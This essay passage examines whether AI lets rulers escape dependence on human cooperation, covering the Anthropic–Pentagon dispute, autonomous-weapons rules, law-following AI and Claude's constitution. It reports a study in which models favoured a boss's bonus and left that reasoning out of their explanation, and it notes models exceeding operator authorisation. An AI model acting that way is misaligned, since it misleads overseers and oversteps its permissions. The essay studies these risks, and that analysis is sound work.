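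Zero Trust may have failed because it flagged everyone with suspicious records, which threatened many officials whom the government still needed. China's human inspectors punish far more officials every year than the system caught, but they can choose whom to spare. Beijing could presumably have forced local governments to keep the system, but it might have lost more cooperation that way than it lost to corruption.

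Corruption is also easier to detect than disloyalty. An official who steals money leaves traces in bank and property records, but one who would abandon the ruler in a crisis may not have done anything yet, and may not even know that he would.

Russian television has begun to replace presenters with AI-generated ones. In 2024 Margarita Simonyan, who heads the state network RT, said that a growing number of its presenters were generated by AI. A generated presenter won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in March 2022 when she ran on to the set of Channel One's evening news with a sign against the invasion of Ukraine. But Ovsyannikova was an editor, and an editor could still change the words that a generated presenter reads out.

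### The engineers

AI systems need engineers and data scientists to build, maintain and retrain them. Gunitsky and Schneier point out that these workers influence which threats a system flags and what information reaches the ruler, and could change either without anyone in the palace noticing. They call these workers "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who murdered several emperors and auctioned the throne in AD 193.

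Russia's government has treated such engineers as hard to replace. When IT specialists began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine, it gave them deferments from conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their companies from taxes. It also excused IT workers from the mobilisation seven months after the invasion. Russia's banks and arms factories needed programmers too, so these measures show that the country needed them but not that the government feared them.

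The comparison with the praetorians exaggerates the engineers' power in one respect. The praetorians were armed and stood close to the emperor, so they could remove him themselves. Engineers could leave a ruler badly informed at a dangerous moment, but they would need an ally with armed forces to remove him.

Even if engineers could restrain a ruler, they might do so only for their own benefit. The praetorians wanted bonuses for themselves rather than rights for the people of Rome. Rulers who needed millions of soldiers and workers sometimes had to offer them the vote or old-age pensions, but a ruler who needs a few hundred engineers can offer them money. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that one person could rule alone, but a small, well-paid group might still be able to rule everyone else.

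### If AI maintained AI

The government would depend less on engineers if AI wrote, tested and repaired its software. The Emirates already use AI to help audit their agents. If AI improved enough, a ruler might need only a few people, or none, to keep the systems running.

He still couldn't judge the work himself. Whether this mattered would depend on premise 4, that AI obeys whoever commands it. He wouldn't need to check an AI that reliably did what he meant, but if it didn't, he would have replaced engineers he could at least question and threaten with machines he understood even less. He could have systems from different developers check one another, but this wouldn't help if they shared the same fault.

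Engineers would also have to build the first system that could maintain itself, knowing that it would make them unnecessary. They could demand a lot in return, or secretly keep some control through the kind of secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe. Afterwards, people would still have to run the power stations and replace broken equipment in data centres until robots could do that too. The objection is therefore strong for today's AI and probably will be for some years, but further automation could make it much weaker.

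### Buying and watching a small group

If 800 engineers could do the work of the Emirates' 80,000 federal employees, the ruler could give each engineer a $1 million bonus for the cost of giving each employee $10,000. His security service could also watch 800 people far more closely than 80,000.

Refusals would be rarer, but each would matter more. Suppose that each person has a 1 per cent chance of refusing a particular order, whatever the others do. Among 80,000 employees, about 800 would refuse, and the rest could probably do the work without them. In a team of ten engineers who run an essential system, the chance that at least one refuses is

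1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 per cent,

but that one person might be able to stop the system. Real people also influence each other, and ten colleagues can agree to refuse much more easily than 80,000 strangers can.

How easily the ruler can replace the engineers probably matters more than how many there are. An essay in Fortune (2026) about autocracies that open up their economies argues that a dictator who loses the support of strong elites risks a coup. Engineers would be a strong elite if nobody else understood the system, but not if the ruler had twenty qualified applicants for every post.

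A ruler also can't know in advance which engineers he will need, and training new ones takes years. So he has to keep many more of them content than his systems require at any one time, as Russia did in 2022. Anyone he appoints to check the engineers' work has to be an engineer too. Even so, most rulers would probably find a few thousand specialists easier to manage than a whole civil service, so relying on engineers would restrain them less than relying on civil servants does now.

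### Suppliers abroad

Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI themselves, so some of the people they depend on will be foreigners. The companies that train the Emirates' federal staff include Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026). Oracle and OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, will operate a giant new data centre in Abu Dhabi.

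In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable model, the United States government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from the company's two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ministry that was using one of those models to handle its permits would have lost it for more than two weeks, with no say in the decision. Suppliers may also refuse some uses on principle, without any order from their government.

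The Emirates have taken some precautions. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that FedAI, their new platform for government AI, has 17 Emirati and foreign partners. This means no single company can withdraw everything. FedAI will also run open models, which anyone can download, on the country's own infrastructure. The US government couldn't switch off an open model already on Emirati computers, but it could block sales of the chips needed to run more such models.

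A ruler might still prefer foreigners. Byzantine emperors recruited their Varangian Guard from Scandinavia and later England, partly because such men had no ties to rival factions at court. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince reportedly paid a company run by Erik Prince, the founder of the private military firm Blackwater, about half a billion dollars for a battalion of foreign soldiers who could put down revolts. A foreign software company would also have no family ties to the ruler's rivals. But American companies, unlike the Varangians, must obey a powerful government at home. That government could use its power over them to restrain a ruler who turned his machines on his own people, or it could overlook what he did as long as he remained a useful ally.

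## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute: who can refuse when soldiers are machines

American AI companies must obey American law, but they can decline to sell something to the government. Anthropic did so in early 2026 over two possible uses of Claude, its family of AI models. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. The dispute is relevant to premise 4 of the dependence argument, that AI will obey whoever commands it, because the two sides were arguing about who decides what a military's AI may refuse.

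### The uses Anthropic ruled out

In July 2025 Anthropic and three other American companies signed contracts with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million each, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho. The Pentagon and other security agencies used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The Pentagon then insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

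The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The American government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a picture of each person's whole life, across the entire population. Amodei accepted that some of this surveillance might be legal, but argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do.

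Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He supports partly autonomous weapons like Ukraine's, and thinks fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence. But he wrote that today's models are too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight such weapons can't be relied on to match the judgement professional troops show every day. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, and that it had not accepted.

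Amodei also said the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make the company remove its safeguards. He called these threats contradictory, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that Claude is essential to it.

### Two laws, two judgments

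On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced the supply-chain designation. He signed the formal determination four days later under two laws. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said that the letter Anthropic received covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which disagreed.

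In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic and found the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The Pentagon may still stop buying Claude, but it may not use other powers to punish a company for refusing its terms and criticising it in public, as Popular AI explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

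In September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The court was applying a different law, which the majority held did not require any bad motive on the company's part, though the dissenting judge thought it did require malice. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it refused to answer, and Anthropic had objected that an operation under consideration would break its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during a real operation.

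That evidence is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim in February that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. The Pentagon's case had weaknesses too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate ClaudeGov, the government version of Claude, after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

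In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

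### An unelected company and an elected government

The Pentagon's best argument is that Americans elect a president and a Congress to decide how the country defends itself, and nobody elected Amodei. A company that sells the air force a jet doesn't choose the jet's targets. If a few AI companies supplied the whole military and each kept a list of forbidden uses, their executives would have a veto over national policy. That would put power in a few hands, which is the danger described in the dependence argument. Soldiers also need equipment they can rely on, and a model that misreads the situation and stops in the middle of a battle could get them killed.

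A Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier AI poses to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). If the technology is as dangerous as Anthropic says, that is at least a reason to want public control over it.

Anthropic can answer that it never claimed the right to make military decisions. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes them and may choose other contractors. He also offered to help it switch to one. Declining to provide a service for two purposes leaves the government free to pursue them by other means, but punishing the refusal warns every other supplier against refusing. Seventeen former national security officials, who served under both parties, made this argument in a brief to the appeals court. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials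 Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes them as saying that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation.

An "any lawful use" standard also lets the executive's own lawyers decide what is lawful until a court rules. This weakness matters more in a crisis than in ordinary times. Yoon's government maintained that his martial law was legal, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that it was not.

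The Pentagon is right that an elected legislature has a better claim to set these limits than a company does. But Congress had not set them, so Anthropic was not overruling Congress. Its refusal also did not amount to a veto, because by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed with xAI, Google and six other technology companies to use their AI on classified systems. A government with eight other suppliers can replace a company that refuses, much as an army can replace a single soldier who refuses.

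OpenAI's experience suggests that the limits themselves were only part of the problem, since the Pentagon can work with a company that says it has similar ones. OpenAI's Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to the principles it published in July, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two companies' contracts may differ in important wording, such as who judges whether a use breaks the rule. OpenAI has also been more deferential in public, stating that companies should help to inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

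### Too few fingers on the button

Amodei had described a larger worry in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He names four tools that an autocracy could use against its own people: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, personalised propaganda, and AI advisers good enough to act as a "virtual Bismarck". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he thinks democracies should never use such surveillance or propaganda on their own citizens. He considers weapons and advisers harder to judge, because democracies may need them for defence. He fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could operate a drone army without anybody else's cooperation.

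Business Today reports a version of Amodei's scenario in which a single leader commands 10 million drones. His reasoning follows the dependence argument, because such drones, unlike soldiers, would never refuse an unlawful order.

As AI becomes more reliable, Anthropic has less reason to keep it out of weapons on safety grounds. But the worry that too few people will control those weapons grows, because a swarm that never malfunctions gives its commander more certain control. If Anthropic's refusal depended only on reliability, it would end once engineers had fixed the problem.

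The AI researcher Yann LeCun has accused Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to get regulation that hurts its competitors, and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, has made a similar charge. The evidence that soldiers' reluctance can stop a self-coup comes from events in Seoul, so it does not depend on whether they are right about the company's motives.

### What American law requires

The most obvious replacement for a soldier's refusal is a law that limits what the machines may do. In the United States the main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote for itself and last revised substantially in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not that a person approve each strike. Senior officials must review most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding,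 although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

The directive does not define "appropriate". *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that people also disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. The definition matters because a weapon that falls outside it does not go through the special review.

Forethought warns that the Pentagon could rescind the directive at any time because it is an internal policy. The Department of Homeland Security quietly revised its own AI directive to let its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the list of prohibited uses. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that each waiver must still comply with the law and that officials must document the reasons. A determined administration could therefore lift such limits without a vote, though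 it would have to complete some paperwork.

Congress could make the rules harder to change by writing them into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework for autonomous weapons that the Senate Armed Services Committee put into its draft of the annual defence bill in June 2026. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also make the directive's reviews a legal requirement, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

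The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which came mostly from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons and included much of a bill by another Democrat, Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping authority over lethal force with humans. Other Democratic proposals were more specific about preventing domestic surveillance. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, so the text was not meant to keep autonomous weapons out of the armed forces.

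None of it was law by early December. The House of Representatives passed its own defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate failed to begin debate on its committee's version and had not returned to it by mid-November. Staff of the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so his text would probably come back.

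But these rules on supervision, manual control and an off switch protect people only from weapons that ignore their operators, not from weapons that obey them. They would also strengthen premise 4 by making command more dependable. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, have an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but it has the same weakness because a single loyal officer could satisfy it. Neither government has said how it would work, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

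A law against using autonomous weapons on domestic opponents would address the danger more directly. Someone would still have to enforce it, and a president attempting a self-coup has already decided to break the law. It would be most useful before any coup attempt, when it would govern which machines officials may buy and how they set them up.

### Sharing command among several people

Another way to replace soldiers' refusal is to make using the machines depend on many people's cooperation. Forethought suggests limiting how much autonomous force any one person may command, requiring several people to authorise its use, and restricting where the weapons can operate.

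A limit on each commander restores the old dependence by simple division. If nobody may command more than 10,000 drones, an army of 10 million needs

10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000 commanders.

With a limit of 100 drones per person, the army needs 100,000 people. These numbers are illustrative, but by setting the limit, a government could decide how many people its army depends on, much as it decides how many officials must sign a cheque.

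A plotter wouldn't need the whole army, however. If 5 per cent of the drones were enough to take the capital while the rest did nothing, 50 loyal commanders could do it under the higher limit, and a president could probably find 50. The limit therefore has to be low enough that even the smallest force able to seize power would need many commanders. A low limit also gives up much of the labour that automation was supposed to save, and it may slow an army down against an enemy without such a rule. Forethought accepts that some of its proposals would slow adoption. A country could reduce these drawbacks by letting commanders control large swarms abroad and requiring many approvals only at home.

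Requiring several people to authorise an action restrains a president only if the president can't choose all of them. Two officers must act together to launch an American nuclear missile, which protects against a rogue officer, but the president can order the launch without anyone else's agreement. In 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next man in line carried out the order that same evening. The refusals contributed to the public anger that later forced Nixon from office, but a president who had just taken control of the capital by force might not have to worry about it.

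Someone outside the executive, such as an official appointed by the legislature or a court, would therefore have to hold at least one key for domestic use. American presidents would probably object that the Constitution makes them commander-in-chief, and they might win. This could be easier to set up in countries where parliament already has to approve the use of troops.

The Pentagon is moving towards a single organisation for these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can set up a command without a new law and notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would still have to confirm its four-star commander, and special powers over budgets and purchasing might need legislation. The Senate committee's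 defence bill would set up a similar command.

A Pentagon memo in early December set deadlines for establishing the Autonomous Warfare Command, including one to choose a commander for the president to nominate by early January, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for the command in Congress is doubtful.

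The reasons for a single command are ordinary, such as training people consistently and buying equipment that works together. It wouldn't necessarily put every drone under one officer, since the army, navy and air force would keep most of the purchasing. But somebody who wanted to misuse the machines might need the cooperation of one headquarters instead of several. The Senate can check the president's choice of commander by rejecting a nominee, but that power ends when the commander takes office.

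Logs of the government's AI use would help legislators and judges notice misuse. Forethought wants the government to keep comprehensive logs and treat them as federal records. Under its proposal, software would flag suspicious activity to a congressional committee or a special court, and national security whistleblowers could go to Congress. Companies can't easily do this monitoring because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

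An investigation months later would not have helped legislators in Seoul, who had less than three hours to act. An automatic warning could have helped if it had reached them when the troops received their orders. The logs would also have to go straight to people outside the executive, because a president who controlled access could classify them. Adam Smith, the Democrat in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has made oversight of the Pentagon his party's top priority there, so Congress may soon be more interested in such a system.

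### An AI that follows the law

The machine itself could also refuse. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors, argues that AI agents in high-stakes work, above all in government, should be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their employers. Because current models can read ordinary legal language, the paper argues, developers could train them to apply a large body of existing law, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. Earlier scholars had imagined that programmers would have to translate statutes into computer code.

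Human officials hesitate to break the law partly because courts can send them to prison. A machine doesn't fear prison, so the proposal would build obedience to the law into the machine before deployment.

Forethought lists several questions that supporters still have to answer, such as which laws an AI should follow and how it should judge whether an action is likely to break them. Yoon's self-coup shows why these questions are hard. The order to drag legislators out of the chamber was plainly unlawful, but flying troops across Seoul is not illegal in itself, and a drone ordered only to fly them there might have judged the order lawful. An AI that asked for a reason before any unusual domestic operation, as Colonel Kim did, might protect a constitution better than one that tried to decide by itself whether the order was legal.

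A law-following AI would also not protect people from bad laws. The bulk purchase of Americans' records may well be legal, and if it is, the AI would carry out some of the surveillance that Anthropic refused to support. A leader with a compliant legislature could also change the law first, and the AI would then follow the new one.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, goes further. It describes the values and conduct the company trains its models to have. Anthropic follows the reasoning of the dependence argument and asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many helpers whom an illegitimate seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

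The document tells Claude to judge legitimacy by asking whether the person gaining power is using a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the action is open or depends on secrecy. A leader who used legal methods to escape all control would fail these tests. But the tests leave more to judgement than a statute does, and the democratic objection still applies because a private company wrote them. A legislature could respond by writing its own standard for AI in government and requiring every supplier to meet it.

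The constitution covers Claude models on general release, and Anthropic says it does not fully fit some of its specialised models, so there is some doubt about how much of it a government version would follow. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also gives suppliers a reason to leave such refusals out. If a model that might refuse makes its maker a security risk, suppliers are safest selling the Pentagon one that never refuses. The Pentagon would have less to fear from a model that refused only a short, published list of acts, such as helping to close a legislature, than from one that turned down researchers' questions unpredictably.

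### Siding with the boss

A written standard shows how developers want a model to behave, which may differ from how it does behave. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested something close to a conflict of loyalties in a business setting. The study asked eight models from eight companies to recommend how much a fictional firm should spend on an investment. A document showed that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the firm's operating income reached $9.8 million.

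The researchers varied three things. The model's instructions specified, in two sentences, whether it worked for the chief executive, the board of directors or an outside auditor. The firm was on course either to beat the target by $40,000 or to miss it by $30,000. The decision was about spending on research, marketing or equipment. Cutting research or marketing would raise this year's income enough to earn the bonus, while cutting equipment would not change that income, so equipment served as a control. All the models had instructions to be objective and consider long-term value. The experiment produced 5,757 recommendations.

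For research and marketing, the researchers compared how much more of the budget the models recommended cutting when the bonus was at risk:

| The model worked for | Extra cut when the bonus was at risk |
|---|---|
| The chief executive | 8.1 percentage points |
| The board | 3.5 percentage points |
| The outside auditor | 4.3 percentage points |

The equipment decision showed no such effect. A shortfall may justify some extra cutting, whoever is asking, so only the difference between the rows is evidence of loyalty. Working for the chief executive instead of the auditor added 3.8 percentage points, or about $3,000 on a budget of $75,000 or $80,000. That gap is weak evidence by itself, because chance would produce one at least as large about 6.5 per cent of the time.

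A follow-up gives clearer support. The model always worked for the chief executive, but the bonus went either to him or to another executive. The extra cut was 12.2 percentage points when the chief executive would benefit and 4.2 when the other executive would. The follow-up covered only four models, but the difference was in the same direction for all of them.

Five of the eight models in the main experiment cut significantly more when their boss's bonus was at risk. The other three, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not. The models So and Imas tested were not chosen at random, and several were older or smaller than the best available when they ran the test in April 2026. The result is therefore a poor guide to how common the behaviour is in current systems.

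In one case that So and Imas reproduce, the model worked out in its private reasoning that the cut would earn the chief executive his bonus, and noted that the bonus should not drive the decision. The explanation it sent him recommended the cut on business grounds and did not mention the bonus. A minister or judge who read only that explanation could not have known that the bonus had come up in the model's reasoning.

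Nobody in the experiment broke a law or gave an improper order, so it doesn't show whether a model would help with a coup. It does suggest that an AI system might favour its superior even if nobody had built in the kind of secret loyalty that Davidson and colleagues describe. Law-following AI would offer little protection against this, because both the larger cut and the smaller one were legal. In a government, the same tendency might affect which threats an AI adviser stressed or how it summarised a protest for the president. The bias was small, but a ministry might ask such a system for thousands of judgements a year.

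AI models in 2026 also sometimes went beyond what their operators had authorised. This should worry a would-be autocrat as well as his opponents, because he could not be certain that his machines would do only what he ordered.

### Who could retrain a model that refuses

If a soldier refuses an order, the government has to find another soldier, who may also refuse. Whoever controls an AI model's training can remove its refusals, and the change applies to every copy at once. Each member of a human army can refuse separately, but an army of identical copies may have only one chance of refusal.

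Claude's constitution is not meant to prevent this. Under it, Claude should not resist retraining or sabotage its developers' work, even if it has strong evidence that somebody has stolen it or that Anthropic itself is guilty of extreme misconduct. In those cases Claude should stop helping and become passive. Anthropic reasons that training may go wrong, and people must be able to correct a model whose values turn out to be bad. Claude's refusal therefore lasts only as long as the people who control its training want it to.

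At present, the company mostly decides what a model will refuse. The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's control over training as part of the risk to the government, and a government has good reason to avoid weapons that depend on a supplier's next update. But if the government takes over the training, the president's subordinates can remove whatever would have restrained the president. The threat to use the Defense Production Act was a move toward such control, since it was meant to make Anthropic remove its safeguards. A government can also get models without these restraints by buying from a company whose models don't refuse, or by downloading an open model and retraining it.

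Divided command could also apply to training. Weapons could be built to accept new software only after several authorities had approved it, at least one of them independent of both the president and the supplier. Testers working for the legislature could check that each version still refused every order on an agreed list. This would take less work than supervising every drone, because there are few versions.

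Retraining would also probably take weeks, because engineers would have to test the new model and install it on machines across the country. A president who discovered at 11 p.m. that his drones wouldn't enter the legislature could not retrain them by 1 a.m. He would have to do it in advance, which would involve more people and might warn his opponents, but only if someone outside his chain of command could see that the retraining had begun.
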